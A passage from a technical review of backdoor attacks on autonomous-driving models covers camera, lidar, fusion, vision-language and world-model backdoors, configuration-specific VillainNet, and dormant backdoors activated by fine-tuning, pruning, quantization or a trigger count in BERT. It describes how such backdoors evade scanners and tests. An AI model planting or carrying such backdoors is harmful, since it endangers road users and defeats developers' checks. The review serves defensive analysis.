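In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) criticise the 2022 study for using static scenes. Their method, DBALD, uses an image generator to add realistic mud or traffic cones to training images. The resulting backdoors can make lane lines vanish, shift sideways or rotate. Average success rates for four models ranged from 81% to 95% on a dataset of highway images, but only from 67% to 77% on one with busy city streets.

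Liao and colleagues ran a physical test using 100 images of real cones on four closed roads, taken by day and by night. They tried only the sideways shift, on one model, and its success rate was 57%, compared with 74% for the same model on the city dataset. They had not retrained the model for the new roads. They calculate this attack's success rate from points along the lane lines rather than from images, so 57% does not mean that a car would leave its lane 57 times out of 100. They report no test in which the model steered a vehicle, so the later study has weaker evidence about driving than the earlier one, although its statistics are better.

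### More sensors, one decision

A lidar detector may catch what a backdoored camera model misses, but an attacker can poison the lidar detector's training data too. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor that made a lidar detector miss a car with a bulky object on its roof. They did not test the attack on pedestrians.

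On recorded scans, the attack hid 92% of the target cars from one detector, 83% from a second and 63% from a third. The backdoored detectors also found 6 to 7 percentage points fewer of the cars without the trigger.

The researchers then mounted a lidar on a real car and drove it towards a Honda sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. With a cargo bag on the Honda's roof, two versions of the backdoor hid it in 96% and 94% of 187 scans. When the Honda was moving, the figures were 95% and 93%. The range tested includes the 14-metre point at which a car at 50 km/h has to brake, so the result is more relevant to a crash than the umbrella videos. But the researchers only checked whether the detector found the Honda in each scan, and did not connect the detector to the brakes.

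The backdoor also responded to objects it had not been trained on. A suitcase in the same place hid the Honda in 76% and 65% of scans. Roof luggage, like an umbrella, is too common to be the trigger for a long-delayed failure. Zhang and colleagues found that adding training examples of cars with various objects on their roofs lowered the backdoor's success rate from 94% to 77%, and this did not require knowing the exact trigger.

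Zhang and colleagues suggest combining lidar with cameras and radar as a defence, but did not test it. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors that combine camera and lidar data, using a trigger that affected only the camera image and left the lidar data clean in both training and testing.

These detectors match each lidar point to a spot in the camera image and add the image features from that spot to the point. Lidar points are sparse, so this step usually discards most of the image, including most of a small trigger. Chaturvedi and colleagues designed their trigger to work despite this loss. They compared their attack with three earlier camera backdoors, including two of the object-detector attacks from the previous section.

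| Combined detector | Three earlier camera backdoors | *BadFusion* |
|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 39%, 47% and 49% | 95.3% |
| Focals Conv-F | 5%, 7% and 8% | 90.5% |
| EPNet | 6%, 92% and 95% | 92.4% |

Combining the sensors gave some protection against the three earlier attacks. On Focals Conv-F, all three failed almost completely. On MVX-Net, they badly damaged the detector's accuracy on clean data, so a developer would probably have rejected the model. Two worked on EPNet, which the researchers attribute to that detector's use of continuous image features instead of isolated points. All of this protection failed against an attacker who had planned for the fusion step.

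The success rates in the table are for shrinking the box around a car, which is less serious than removing the box. A car whose box is too small is still on the object list, and the planner may well brake for it. On MVX-Net, the researchers also tried two ways of making cars disappear, which succeeded 90% and 95% of the time. All these tests used recorded street scenes and cars that were easy to detect.

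The detectors in *BadFusion* had redundant sensors, but a single learned model made the decision. The lidar recorded the target car correctly, but the model had learned to give the wrong answer. Adding a third sensor to the same model might not help, because the backdoor is in the part that combines the sensor data.

Two detectors that decide separately are harder to defeat than one if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a trigger hides a pedestrian from the camera detector 95% of the time, and a separate lidar detector misses 5% of pedestrians. If the misses are unrelated, both detectors miss the pedestrian 4.75% of the time. But if one contractor labelled the data for both, the same trigger may affect both. If the lidar detector misses the pedestrian in 90% of the cases where the camera detector does, both miss her 85.5% of the time.

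A car with separate detectors also needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports a person, it will also brake for the false alarms of both. In Tempe, Uber responded to false alarms by adding a pause before the car braked. After removing the pause, Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

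Volvo's emergency braking was much closer to an independent decision than anything in *BadFusion*, because it came from a different company and could brake even when Uber's software did not. In simulation, it avoided 17 of 20 crashes. This is modest evidence for independent braking, and it comes from an ordinary failure rather than a backdoor. Whether such a system would also withstand a backdoor depends on who supplied its model and data.

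### Models that plan from video or language

Some newer systems plan from video or from images and text together, so a backdoor in them can change the manoeuvre without removing anything from an object list. In BadVLMDriver (2024), an early example, an ordinary object in view made a vision-language model choose a dangerous action such as sudden acceleration. A 2025 study used the trajectories of other vehicles as the trigger. A tester who checks single frames for suspicious objects could miss such a trigger because it consists of movement.

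*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces GLA, a backdoor that activates only when the camera image contains certain graffiti and the text input contains an expression in a language other than English. Testing thousands of road scenes with the usual English instructions would not activate it, and neither would varying the instructions while using ordinary scenes. Requiring both triggers also makes accidental activation less likely, which could delay the first failure.

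*BadDreamer* targets a video world model, which takes recent camera frames and predicts the next ones. A separate action model then uses the world model's internal representation of that future to plan the car's path. The researchers poisoned only the world model and trained the action model on clean data. When a delivery rider in yellow approaches the car, the backdoored world model predicts a future in which the rider is gone, and the action model plans to drive on.

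| Result with the rider in all four input frames | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Rider absent from every predicted frame | 18.8% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continues when the car should yield | 17.5% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 86.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it links the false prediction to the unsafe plan in the same scene. The clean system also fails on this measure in 12.5% of cases. After the same correction used for the miss rates in the previous section, the backdoor caused failures in about 84% of the scenes that the clean system would have handled.

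On ordinary scenes, the backdoored system planned paths slightly more accurately than the clean one, with an error of 33.8 compared with 37.2, so routine tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Tests with other riders might have, because a rider in blue set off the full failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Both rates are well above the clean system's 12.5% for the yellow rider. The comparison is imperfect, because there are no clean-system figures for the blue rider or the bicycle, but it suggests that this backdoor is less selective than an attacker would want.

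The rider is still visible in the current camera frame, so a separate object detector would probably report him. Engineers could then treat his absence from the predicted future as a warning, but the experiment did not include such a check. It used a single front camera and recorded scenes into which the researchers had edited the rider. It was also open-loop, meaning the plans did not control the car. The researchers counted a plan as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have yielded, and they did not measure collisions.

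### Which tests let the model drive

| Study | Test closest to real driving | Closed-loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two vehicles on real roads, one of which hit trees | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | 100 images from closed roads | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lidar scans from a car approaching another car | No |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Recorded street scenes | No |
| *BadDreamer* | Recorded video with a rider edited in | No |

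An open-loop result could overstate or understate the danger. A car that starts to swerve gets a different view of the road, perhaps without the trigger, and may correct itself. But the first error may also put the car at an angle that was rare in its training data, which may make the next error larger.

Researchers have run larger closed-loop tests of adversarial attacks, which don't require a backdoor. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on the back of their own vehicle. A camera tracks how the victim's car responds, and software changes the picture on the screen to keep that car on the attacker's route. In simulation, the attack led the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also tested the attack on a small physical car.

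Sun and colleagues kept adjusting the picture because the car might otherwise have returned to its original route. A backdoor with a fixed response can't make such adjustments, so it would be poorly suited to diverting a car across a city. Hiding a pedestrian takes much less time. In the 50 km/h example, the detector has to miss her for only about two seconds.

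## VillainNet: a backdoor in one configuration of a model

Some backdoors work in only one configuration of a model, unlike those in the last two sections, which depend only on the model's input. In *VillainNet*, a Georgia Tech study, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) built a configuration-specific backdoor in a type of model called a SuperNet.

### One set of weights, many networks

A SuperNet is a neural network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks. The subnetworks share one set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and each uses only some of them. Larger subnetworks are usually more accurate, and smaller ones are faster.

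*Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design that VillainNet attacks. Its SuperNet has five stages, each of which can have two, three or four layers. Each layer can have one of three widths and one of three filter sizes, which gives 9 possible settings per layer, 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 7,371 per stage, and 7,371⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, possible subnetworks. The subnetworks share weights, so storing all of them takes only 7.7 million numbers.

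Cai and colleagues used their SuperNet to pick one subnetwork for each kind of device, such as a new phone or an old one. Later systems switch subnetworks while running. *SuperServe* (Khare, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for servers that can switch in under a millisecond because the shared weights are already in memory.

Oygenblik and colleagues imagine a car that uses a slow, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly in a storm and a faster one in clear weather. Some research systems for driving already adapt in similar ways. *SWAN* (2026) describes a detector that runs more or fewer layers as the available computing power changes, for instance when the processor overheats. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its perception effort to the difficulty of the traffic scene.

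### Why the other subnetworks stay silent

A subnetwork's answer depends on all the weights it uses and how its layers connect. If the software skips or narrows a layer, the later layers receive different values. A combination of weights that makes one subnetwork respond to the trigger with a wrong answer may therefore not have that effect in another, even if the two share most of their weights.

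Weight sharing also makes it harder for an attacker to confine a backdoor to one subnetwork. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a SuperNet in the ordinary way, all 1,000 of the subnetworks they sampled responded to the trigger, so a test of any one of them would have exposed the backdoor. When they poisoned only one subnetwork, the backdoor still spread through the shared weights, and many other subnetworks responded to more than half of the triggered images. VillainNet's training procedure limits this spread.

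A car with such a backdoor fails only if the trigger is in view while the affected subnetwork is running. Suppose the car encounters the trigger once every 1,000 hours of driving and uses that subnetwork 2% of the time. If the two are independent, the backdoor will activate about once every 50,000 hours. The failure could therefore take a long time to appear even if the trigger is a fairly common object, which would soon reveal an ordinary backdoor.

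But the attacker also has to learn how the SuperNet is built and how the car selects a subnetwork. Oygenblik and colleagues think a skilled attacker could work this out from the software, but they list the gap between abstract subnetworks and real driving conditions as a limitation of their study. They also point out that training a SuperNet can take more than 1,000 GPU hours, which encourages organisations to share pretrained ones and gives an attacker a chance to supply one with a backdoor.

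### What the experiments found

The researchers used a small SuperNet based on MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, and a larger one based on ResNet. They trained both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign set. For each combination of SuperNet and dataset, they ran six attacks, each aimed at a different subnetwork.

| SuperNet | Images | Lowest success rate in target | Mean | Highest |
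|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | Traffic signs | 75.0% | 90.7% | 99.3% |
| ResNet | Traffic signs | 94.7% | 97.5% | 99.6% |

Oygenblik and colleagues summarise the attack success rate as about 99%. Half of the 24 attacks reached that level, and the mean was 96.2%. The small SuperNet did worst on traffic signs, and that pairing of model and task is the closest to a car's onboard model.

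The backdoor sometimes also worked outside its target subnetwork. In one ResNet attack on CIFAR-10, it worked on 99.4% of triggered images in the smallest subnetwork. In another, it worked on 72.3% in the largest. A tester would probably try both of those subnetworks.

### Where the figure of 66 comes from

To estimate how hard the backdoor is to find, the researchers ran 12 more attacks on the MobileNetV3 SuperNet with traffic signs. After each attack, they tested 1,000 randomly sampled subnetworks with the trigger. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above the mean for a clean SuperNet.

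Between 4 and 67 subnetworks in each thousand met this standard. Dividing 1,000 by the count gives the average number of random samples needed to find one, which ranged from 15 to 250. The mean of the 12 estimates is 66, but two difficult cases raise it, and the median is about 30. The number could exceed 250, since a longer version of *VillainNet* (2025) includes attacks after which none of 100 sampled subnetworks was detectable.

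Testers would have had little warning of the backdoor from accuracy on ordinary signs. The sampled subnetworks averaged 94.8% to 95.9% after the attacks, compared with 96.0% for a clean SuperNet.

A real defender would probably need more samples than these figures suggest. The researchers knew the trigger and did not run a backdoor scanner, which has to find evidence of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Some of the subnetworks they counted as detectable also responded so weakly that a scanner could easily miss the backdoor. After one attack they counted 66 as detectable, although none of the 1,000 subnetworks responded to more than 8.5% of triggered images.

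The two-standard-deviation rule is also a doubtful measure of detection. If the success rates in a clean SuperNet followed a bell curve, the rule would still flag about 23 in every 1,000 subnetworks. Five of the 12 attacks produced fewer than 30 flagged subnetworks, and Oygenblik and colleagues give no count from a clean SuperNet for comparison.

### How many subnetworks to sample

Suppose that a share p of the subnetworks would reveal the backdoor and that the scanner never errs. Then n random samples will find it with probability

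1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 66, a defender who tests 66 subnetworks has only a 63% chance of finding the backdoor, because 66 is the average number of tests needed. Testing 200 raises the chance to about 95%.

| Share that reveals the backdoor | Chance of finding it with 200 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 99.9% | 89 |
| 1 in 66 | 95% | 197 |
| 1 in 250 | 55% | 748 |
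| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | About 3 million |

Random sampling needs roughly 3/p samples to find a backdoor present in a fraction p of subnetworks, so it would be infeasible if only one subnetwork in 2 × 10¹⁹ were affected.

Scanner errors lower the chance of detecting the backdoor. A scanner that recognises only half of the affected subnetworks has the same effect as halving p. With a share of 1 in 66, the chance of success with 200 samples falls from 95% to 78%, assuming the scanner's misses are independent. If the scanner can't recognise this kind of trigger at all, scanning more subnetworks won't help. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean subnetworks will also raise about two false alarms in 200 tests, each of which someone has to investigate.

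### Testing the subnetworks a car can select

Random sampling mostly picks subnetworks that no car would use. Khare and colleagues' scheduler chooses only from those with the best accuracy for their speed, about 1,000 out of 10¹⁹. In *CompOFA*, Sahni, Varshini and colleagues (2021) cut the number to 243 by making depth and width increase together. Their SuperNet took half as long to train and had an equally good trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Measurement-Driven Sub-Network Selection for On-Premise Retrieval-Augmented Factory Agents* (2026) uses a SuperNet for language models with only 11 candidates.

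Suppose a car can select from 243 subnetworks and an attacker has put a backdoor in just one. With a scanner that makes no errors, testing all 243 would find the backdoor, and testing 200 of them, chosen at random without repeats, would find it 82% of the time. If the defender didn't know which 243 the car uses and drew 200 random samples from all 2 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, the tests would almost certainly find nothing, so knowing the list helps far more than running more tests.

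The attacker can't avoid these tests by choosing a subnetwork outside the list, because the car would never run it. Half of the 24 attacks in the table of success rates targeted subnetworks that, according to Oygenblik and colleagues, do not offer the best trade-off, so a scheduler like Khare and colleagues' would not select them. The other half targeted the smallest subnetwork, the largest or an evenly proportioned medium one. These are obvious choices for a tester too, though a real attacker could pick a less obvious subnetwork from the list.

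The SuperNets in the study also had far fewer than 10¹⁹ subnetworks. The longer version of *VillainNet* explains that all layers in a stage had the same width. If only depth and width varied, three choices of each in five stages would give 9⁵, or 59,049, subnetworks. At one minute per test, one GPU could check them all in 41 days.

Testing the whole list gives good protection only under certain conditions:

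- The car's software must refuse to run any subnetwork that is not on the list.
- Testers must check rarely used subnetworks as carefully as common ones. An attacker who wants a long delay would probably choose one reserved for unusual conditions, which months of ordinary driving might never activate.
- Developers must retest every entry after retraining, because a change meant for one subnetwork can alter the shared weights of the others.

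Some adaptive models have too many configurations for developers to test each one. *SWAN*'s detector decides layer by layer whether to continue, based partly on the scene. A model with 20 layers that could skip any of them would have about a million possible paths. Its developers could restrict it to a smaller set, which would make it somewhat less flexible, or accept that they can test only a sample.

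The computer that runs the model is also part of the configuration. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that are triggered by the computing environment, such as its numerical precision, regardless of the input image. A model could therefore pass its tests on a developer's server and fail in the car. At least some tests need to use the car's own hardware, software and numerical settings.

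### The hijacked taxi

The university's publicity went well beyond these experiments. In January 2026, Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* described a scenario in which a self-driving taxi's response to rain activates VillainNet, and hackers then take control of the taxi, hold the passengers hostage and threaten to crash it.

| Claim in the publicity | What the researchers tested |
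|---|---|
| Attackers gain control of the vehicle | Subnetworks gave wrong labels to still images |
| Rain and changing road conditions could activate the backdoor | Chosen subnetworks, with no car selecting them in response to weather |
| The attack succeeds 99% of the time | Success in the target ranged from 75.0% to 99.9% |
| Any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI could be affected | Two SuperNets based on the *Once-for-All* design |
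| Checking for the backdoor takes 66 times more computing and is not feasible | 1,000 subnetworks after each of 12 attacks, using a known trigger |

The hijacking claim has the least support. A wrong sign label might cause a dangerous manoeuvre, but an attacker would need some other access to the vehicle to steer it or negotiate over its passengers. The study did not test pedestrian detection, planning or a moving car, and Oygenblik and colleagues say they did not try the attack on any production system.

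The claim about computing is also too strong. The factor of 66 is relative to the computing needed to check one subnetwork, and a company with enough computing power for one scan probably has enough for 66. Oygenblik and colleagues completed their whole evaluation in about 100 hours on university equipment. Scanning for an unknown trigger would take longer than their checks did, but the computing required would still be modest for a car with a few hundred configurations.

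Georgia Tech's underlying warning is sound, because a developer who scans a single configuration could approve a SuperNet with a working backdoor in another.

### Whether any production car uses a SuperNet

A limited search of public sources found no reports of a production vehicle running a SuperNet. This is only weak evidence that none does, because manufacturers seldom publish enough detail about their onboard models to tell.

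The car industry has used related methods. *Using Neural Architecture Search to Achieve Panoptic Segmentation in a Mobility Environment*, by Yamaguchi, Kawana and colleagues, describes work at Woven Planet, a Toyota company now called Woven by Toyota. The team used an automated search to design a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, and it ran in half the time of the standard network with comparable performance. The search produced a single fixed network, so a car using it would have no subnetworks to switch between.

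OmniML, a startup co-founded by one of the *Once-for-All* researchers, had customers in autonomous driving, according to EdgeIR's *OmniML secures $10M for edge-optimized ML model development*. Nvidia later bought the company, and The Decoder's *Nvidia shows interest in smaller AI models that run on local hardware* suggested that the purchase might improve Nvidia's chips for cars, robots and drones. Neither article reports a SuperNet in a vehicle, and OmniML's methods could also produce a fixed network for each customer.

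A SuperNet for pedestrian detection is technically plausible. *DetOFA* (2023) presents a method for training SuperNets to detect objects, a task that VillainNet did not attempt. Deploying one still takes manual work to build the SuperNet and predict how fast its subnetworks will run on a given device. This work, which *AutoTailor* (2025) aims to automate, may be one reason to prefer a fixed model.

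If a manufacturer installs only one subnetwork from a SuperNet, the car has a single configuration to test. A backdoor in that subnetwork would then behave like an ordinary backdoor with a rare trigger. But a test of the original SuperNet could still miss it, so the manufacturer should test the extracted subnetwork even if the supplier has already tested the SuperNet.

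## Backdoors that wait for a model change or a count

Before installing a supplier's model in a car, engineers may fine-tune it on their own images, compress it to fit the car's computer and convert it to a format the car's chips can run. Researchers have built backdoors that stay dormant until one of these steps activates them. VillainNet's backdoor responds to its trigger in at least one configuration of the delivered model, but these backdoors do not respond in any.

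### Fine-tuning as the switch

Fine-tuning normally weakens a backdoor, as it did with Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack. *Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates instead. In the paper's scenario, a company acquires a trained model, checks its accuracy, scans it for backdoors and builds it into a product. Customers then fine-tune the model on their own devices but lack the computing power and expertise to scan it again.

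Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each of which makes the model fit the new images slightly better. The attacker prepares the model so that these steps also bring back its response to the trigger, even if all of the customer's images are clean.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The dormant model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 0.16% of triggered images, about the same as the 0.18% for a model without a backdoor. After fine-tuning on 100 clean images, it assigned that label to 98.2%. The researchers also tested the attack on ten-class sets of photographs from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face collection VGGFace, using two types of network. Once active, the backdoor succeeded 90% to 99% of the time.

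A cautious company could fine-tune a copy of the model as a trial and scan the result. Ning and colleagues designed a backdoor that could evade this check because it responds only to fine-tuning on a particular kind of data, such as digits with a white border. When the fine-tuning set contained none of these digits, the attack's success rate stayed at 0.4%. It reached 5% when the digits made up 40% of the set, 57% at 80% and almost 100% when the set contained nothing else. Similarly, a carmaker's trial with general road images could miss a backdoor that a later update with images from one city or one new camera would activate. Images from one city vary far more than digits with a white border, so the effect might be weaker on real roads. Testing the model after the actual update would still be safer than relying on a trial.

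Repairs to the model may not last either. The usual repair is to retrain it on triggered images with the correct labels. This lowered the attack's success rate, but the next round of ordinary fine-tuning raised it again.

Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, introduced a similar attack called DeferBad. They tested three image classifiers, ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, with a visible trigger and a nearly invisible one. On CIFAR-10, the dormant backdoors succeeded on 0.04% to 0.60% of triggered images. After they fine-tuned the models on clean images, the visible trigger worked 86% to 94% of the time and the nearly invisible one 49% to 85%. They also ran the attack on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

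The new images did not have to resemble the old ones closely. Fine-tuning on heavily or lightly compressed JPEG versions of the images also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates from 42% to 99%. But in some runs where the owner updated more of the network's layers, the success rate stayed below 10%.

Shin and Park point out that such an attack is hard to trace. The supplier's file passed its tests, and the owner's own update was the last event before the first failure. An investigator would need the delivered file and every later version, and would have to test each one with the suspected trigger to find where the response changed.

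### Fine-tuning for a new task

In DeferBad, the model's owner fine-tunes it for the task it already does. Developers often take a general model and fine-tune all of it for a new task, which is a harder test for a dormant backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) ran that test by fine-tuning a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs to sort aerial and satellite images into 45 classes. Fine-tuning raised the dormant backdoor's success rate only from 7% to 12%.

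The 2022 attack did better on a second task with only two classes, detecting tumours in tissue samples. The trigger made the model give the attacker's chosen answer on 63% of the images that belonged to the other class. So the attack can still work after a change of task, but its success depends heavily on which task the owner chooses.

Jin and colleagues also built their own attack, whose success rate rose from 0.01% to 87% on the satellite images. The attacker must foresee the owner's task and collect some similar data. A supplier to the car industry could easily guess that a customer will want to detect pedestrians, but guessing the task may not be enough. In one experiment, the attacker prepared for photographs of house-number digits, but the owner fine-tuned on handwritten digits. The success rate fell from 45% to 0.04%, even though the labels were the same. An attacker who prepared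 with public street photographs might fail in the same way if the carmaker's cameras produced very different images.

### Compression and other routine changes

Compression can switch on a backdoor without further training. One form is pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied a common pattern that removes two of every four neighbouring weights. Nvidia's chips have supported this pattern since the A100, and it can make a model run up to twice as fast. In the backdoored model, the weights that pruning removes had been masking the response to the trigger.

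The researchers tested ten networks, one on MNIST, eight on CIFAR-10 and one on Tiny ImageNet. Two versions of the attack had average success rates of 3.7% and 4.1% before pruning and 99.9% after. Fine-tuning the pruned models on clean images left the rate at 99.7% or higher. In the MNIST network, one version already worked 9.5% of the time before pruning, which a tester who knew the trigger might have noticed.

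After compressing a model, engineers normally check that it hasn't lost too much accuracy. These models would have passed, because their average accuracy on clean images rose by about a point.

Rounding the weights can have the same effect as pruning them. Engineers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, a step called quantization. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that had almost no effect at 32 bits and a strong one at 8 bits. Quantization activated the backdoor in every network trained on Tiny ImageNet, but not in a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Pruning a tenth of the weights also activated the backdoor in most of the networks.

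An owner may also have to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. This is called machine unlearning. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) presents a backdoor that unlearning activates. An attacker who had supplied the examples might be able to time the failure by requesting their deletion. Shin and Park consider earlier attacks of this kind less practical than their own, because few services offer unlearning and the attacker has to intervene a second time.

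In all these cases the owner changes the model's weights. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a delayed backdoor doesn't need this change. The attack targets visual prompt learning, in which the owner leaves a general model, the backbone, unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels to add to every image. This pattern, called the prompt, is usually a border and lets the backbone do a new task. The backdoor works only when both the learned prompt and the trigger are present.

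They tested three backbones, ResNet18, ResNet50 and BiT-M-RN50, on CIFAR-10, house-number digits and satellite images. Once the owner had trained a prompt on clean data, the backdoor succeeded about 97% to 99% of the time. Without a prompt, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 0.10% of ImageNet photographs, the same rate as in a backbone with no backdoor. The comparison between the rates with and without a prompt is a little rough, because the researchers measured them on different sets of images.

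A buyer could have found some clues to the backdoor in the backbone's accuracy. The backdoored ResNet50 scored 72% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the clean model. With a prompt, it scored 91% on CIFAR-10, compared with the clean model's 52%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. When the attacker prepared a ResNet18 with a different set of photographs, its CIFAR-10 accuracy matched the clean model's, and the backdoor still worked 97.6% of the time.

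| Study | Step that switches the backdoor on | Images | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Fine-tuning | MNIST | 0.16% | 98.2% |
| Shin and Park | Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | 0.04% to 0.60% | 49% to 94% |
| Guo and colleagues | Pruning | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 3.7% and 4.1% (averages) | 99.9% (average) |
| Yang and colleagues | Learning a prompt | CIFAR-10, house numbers, satellite images | 0.10% (on ImageNet) | About 97% to 99% |
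| Jin and colleagues | Fine-tuning for a new task | Satellite images | 0.01% | 87% |

All the models in the table assign one label to a whole image, and none of these studies tested whether a dormant backdoor can make an object detector miss a pedestrian. Such an attack seems plausible, since detectors use many of the same networks and developers fine-tune and compress them in the same ways. But Chan and colleagues found that hiding a person from a detector is harder than making it detect one who isn't there, so the success rates might well be lower.

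### The tested file and the installed file

If a tester who knows the trigger shows the delivered model 1,000 triggered images and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the trigger works less than 0.3% of the time in that model. But the car will run the fine-tuned model, and testing the delivered one gives almost no evidence about it, even with a million images. In Shin and Park's ResNet18 with the visible trigger, the trigger worked 0.07% of the time in the delivered model and 94% of the time after fine-tuning.

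Fine-tuning and compression usually change the behaviour of a model without a backdoor only slightly, so a test of the delivered file is a fair guide to how the installed one will behave. With a dormant backdoor, the two files behave differently on images with the trigger but alike on all others, so an engineer who compares them on ordinary test data will see nothing wrong.

Scanning for unknown triggers has much the same problem, because most scanners look for signs that a model responds to some trigger. None of the seven scanners that Ning and colleagues tried flagged the hibernated model. Dormant backdoors can still leave traces. One of the methods Shin and Park tried picked up a signal from DeferBad, although it was much weaker than an ordinary backdoor's.

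Checksums can also give false reassurance. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents that engineers use to confirm the file hasn't changed. In *BadBone* the backbone in use is identical to the one the buyer tested, so its checksum would match even with the backdoor active. The check has to cover everything that affects the output, including any prompt, the software that prepares the images, and the numerical settings of the car's computer.

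Guo and colleagues advise repeating backdoor checks after pruning and after any fine-tuning. This is sound advice, but a compressed model can be harder to scan. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences against an ordinary backdoor that was active from the start. One scanner found the backdoor in two full-precision models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs, but missed it in the 8-bit version of each. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in both 8-bit versions. The conversion left accuracy and attack success unchanged to a tenth of a percentage point, so it probably disrupted the scanner's calculations without affecting the backdoor.

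This experiment was small and tested one simple kind of backdoor, but together with *Silent Until Sparse*, it suggests that testers should scan both the full-precision and compressed files. The full-precision file is easier to scan but may contain only a dormant backdoor, and the compressed file may contain an active one that the scanner can't detect. Pandey and Ye likewise recommend scanning before quantization and then checking the exact configuration that will be deployed.

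These checks are feasible if the manufacturer makes every change centrally, so that all cars of one type receive the same final file. Ning and colleagues' scenario, in which every customer fine-tunes the model, is much harder to test. If 10,000 cars each adapted their detector to local roads, there would be 10,000 installed models, and testing one would provide little evidence about the others.

### Waiting for a count

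The owner knows when a model is changed and can test it afterwards, but doesn't know when a backdoor that counts will activate. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* that backdoors like DeferBad are not truly delayed, because they depend on retraining. Their own backdoor counts how often the trigger has appeared while the model is running, and the model answers normally until the count reaches a limit. They imagine a financial chatbot that answers a common question about a share sensibly thousands of times, then starts telling customers to buy it.

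This attack takes more access than most of those described so far, because the attacker has to add a small piece of logic to the model's structure, which poisoned training data alone can't do. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker gets full access to the model file while someone is packaging or distributing it. The model also has to store the count from one input to the next.

The researchers tested the attack on BERT, a language model, using four text-classification benchmarks. They set the limit at 500 appearances of the trigger.

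| Benchmark | Clean accuracy, honest model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Success once active |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 96.3% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| OffensEval | 85.2% | 84.6% | 99.8% |
| Twitter | 95.1% | 94.2% | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports clean accuracy above 94%, but only two of the four benchmarks reached that level. Comparison with a model that has no backdoor is more informative, and it shows that the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. In runs of 700 triggered inputs, the attack almost never succeeded before the 400th input, succeeded occasionally between the 400th and the 500th, and succeeded nearly every time after that.

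Ding and colleagues argue that a count would let an attacker use everyday words as triggers. A backdoor that responded at once to a common word would ruin the model's accuracy and so be noticed. The same reasoning would apply to objects on the street. For example, an umbrella backdoor that ignored the first few thousand umbrellas could go undetected through a winter of testing. The experiments used only rare strings of letters as triggers, so they did not test the argument about everyday words.

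The researchers also claim that a tester is very unlikely to expose the backdoor by trying triggers before the limit. If each attempt has a small chance δ of success, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which stays close to 1 unless n is very large. But this formula treats the attempts as independent, and in their design every appearance of the trigger adds to the count. A tester who knew the trigger could reach the limit by showing it 500 times, which takes 50 seconds at 10 frames a second. Even a limit of 10,000 would take only 17 minutes. The formula is a better guide when the tester doesn't know the trigger, or when the count depends on something that is hard to speed up, such as the number of trips.

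### Whether a pedestrian detector could count

Ding and colleagues did not test driving or a vision model. They say the method would extend easily to images, but report no experiment that shows it.

The main obstacle is memory. A detector that handles each frame separately computes its output yₜ from the current image xₜ alone:

yₜ = f(xₜ).

If the weights and numerical settings stay the same, the same image gives the same boxes on the first day and the four-hundredth. A detector that counts also needs a stored value s, which it reads and updates at every frame:

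yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, xₜ).

An attacker would have to add this storage to the detector or put the count in another part of the car's software.

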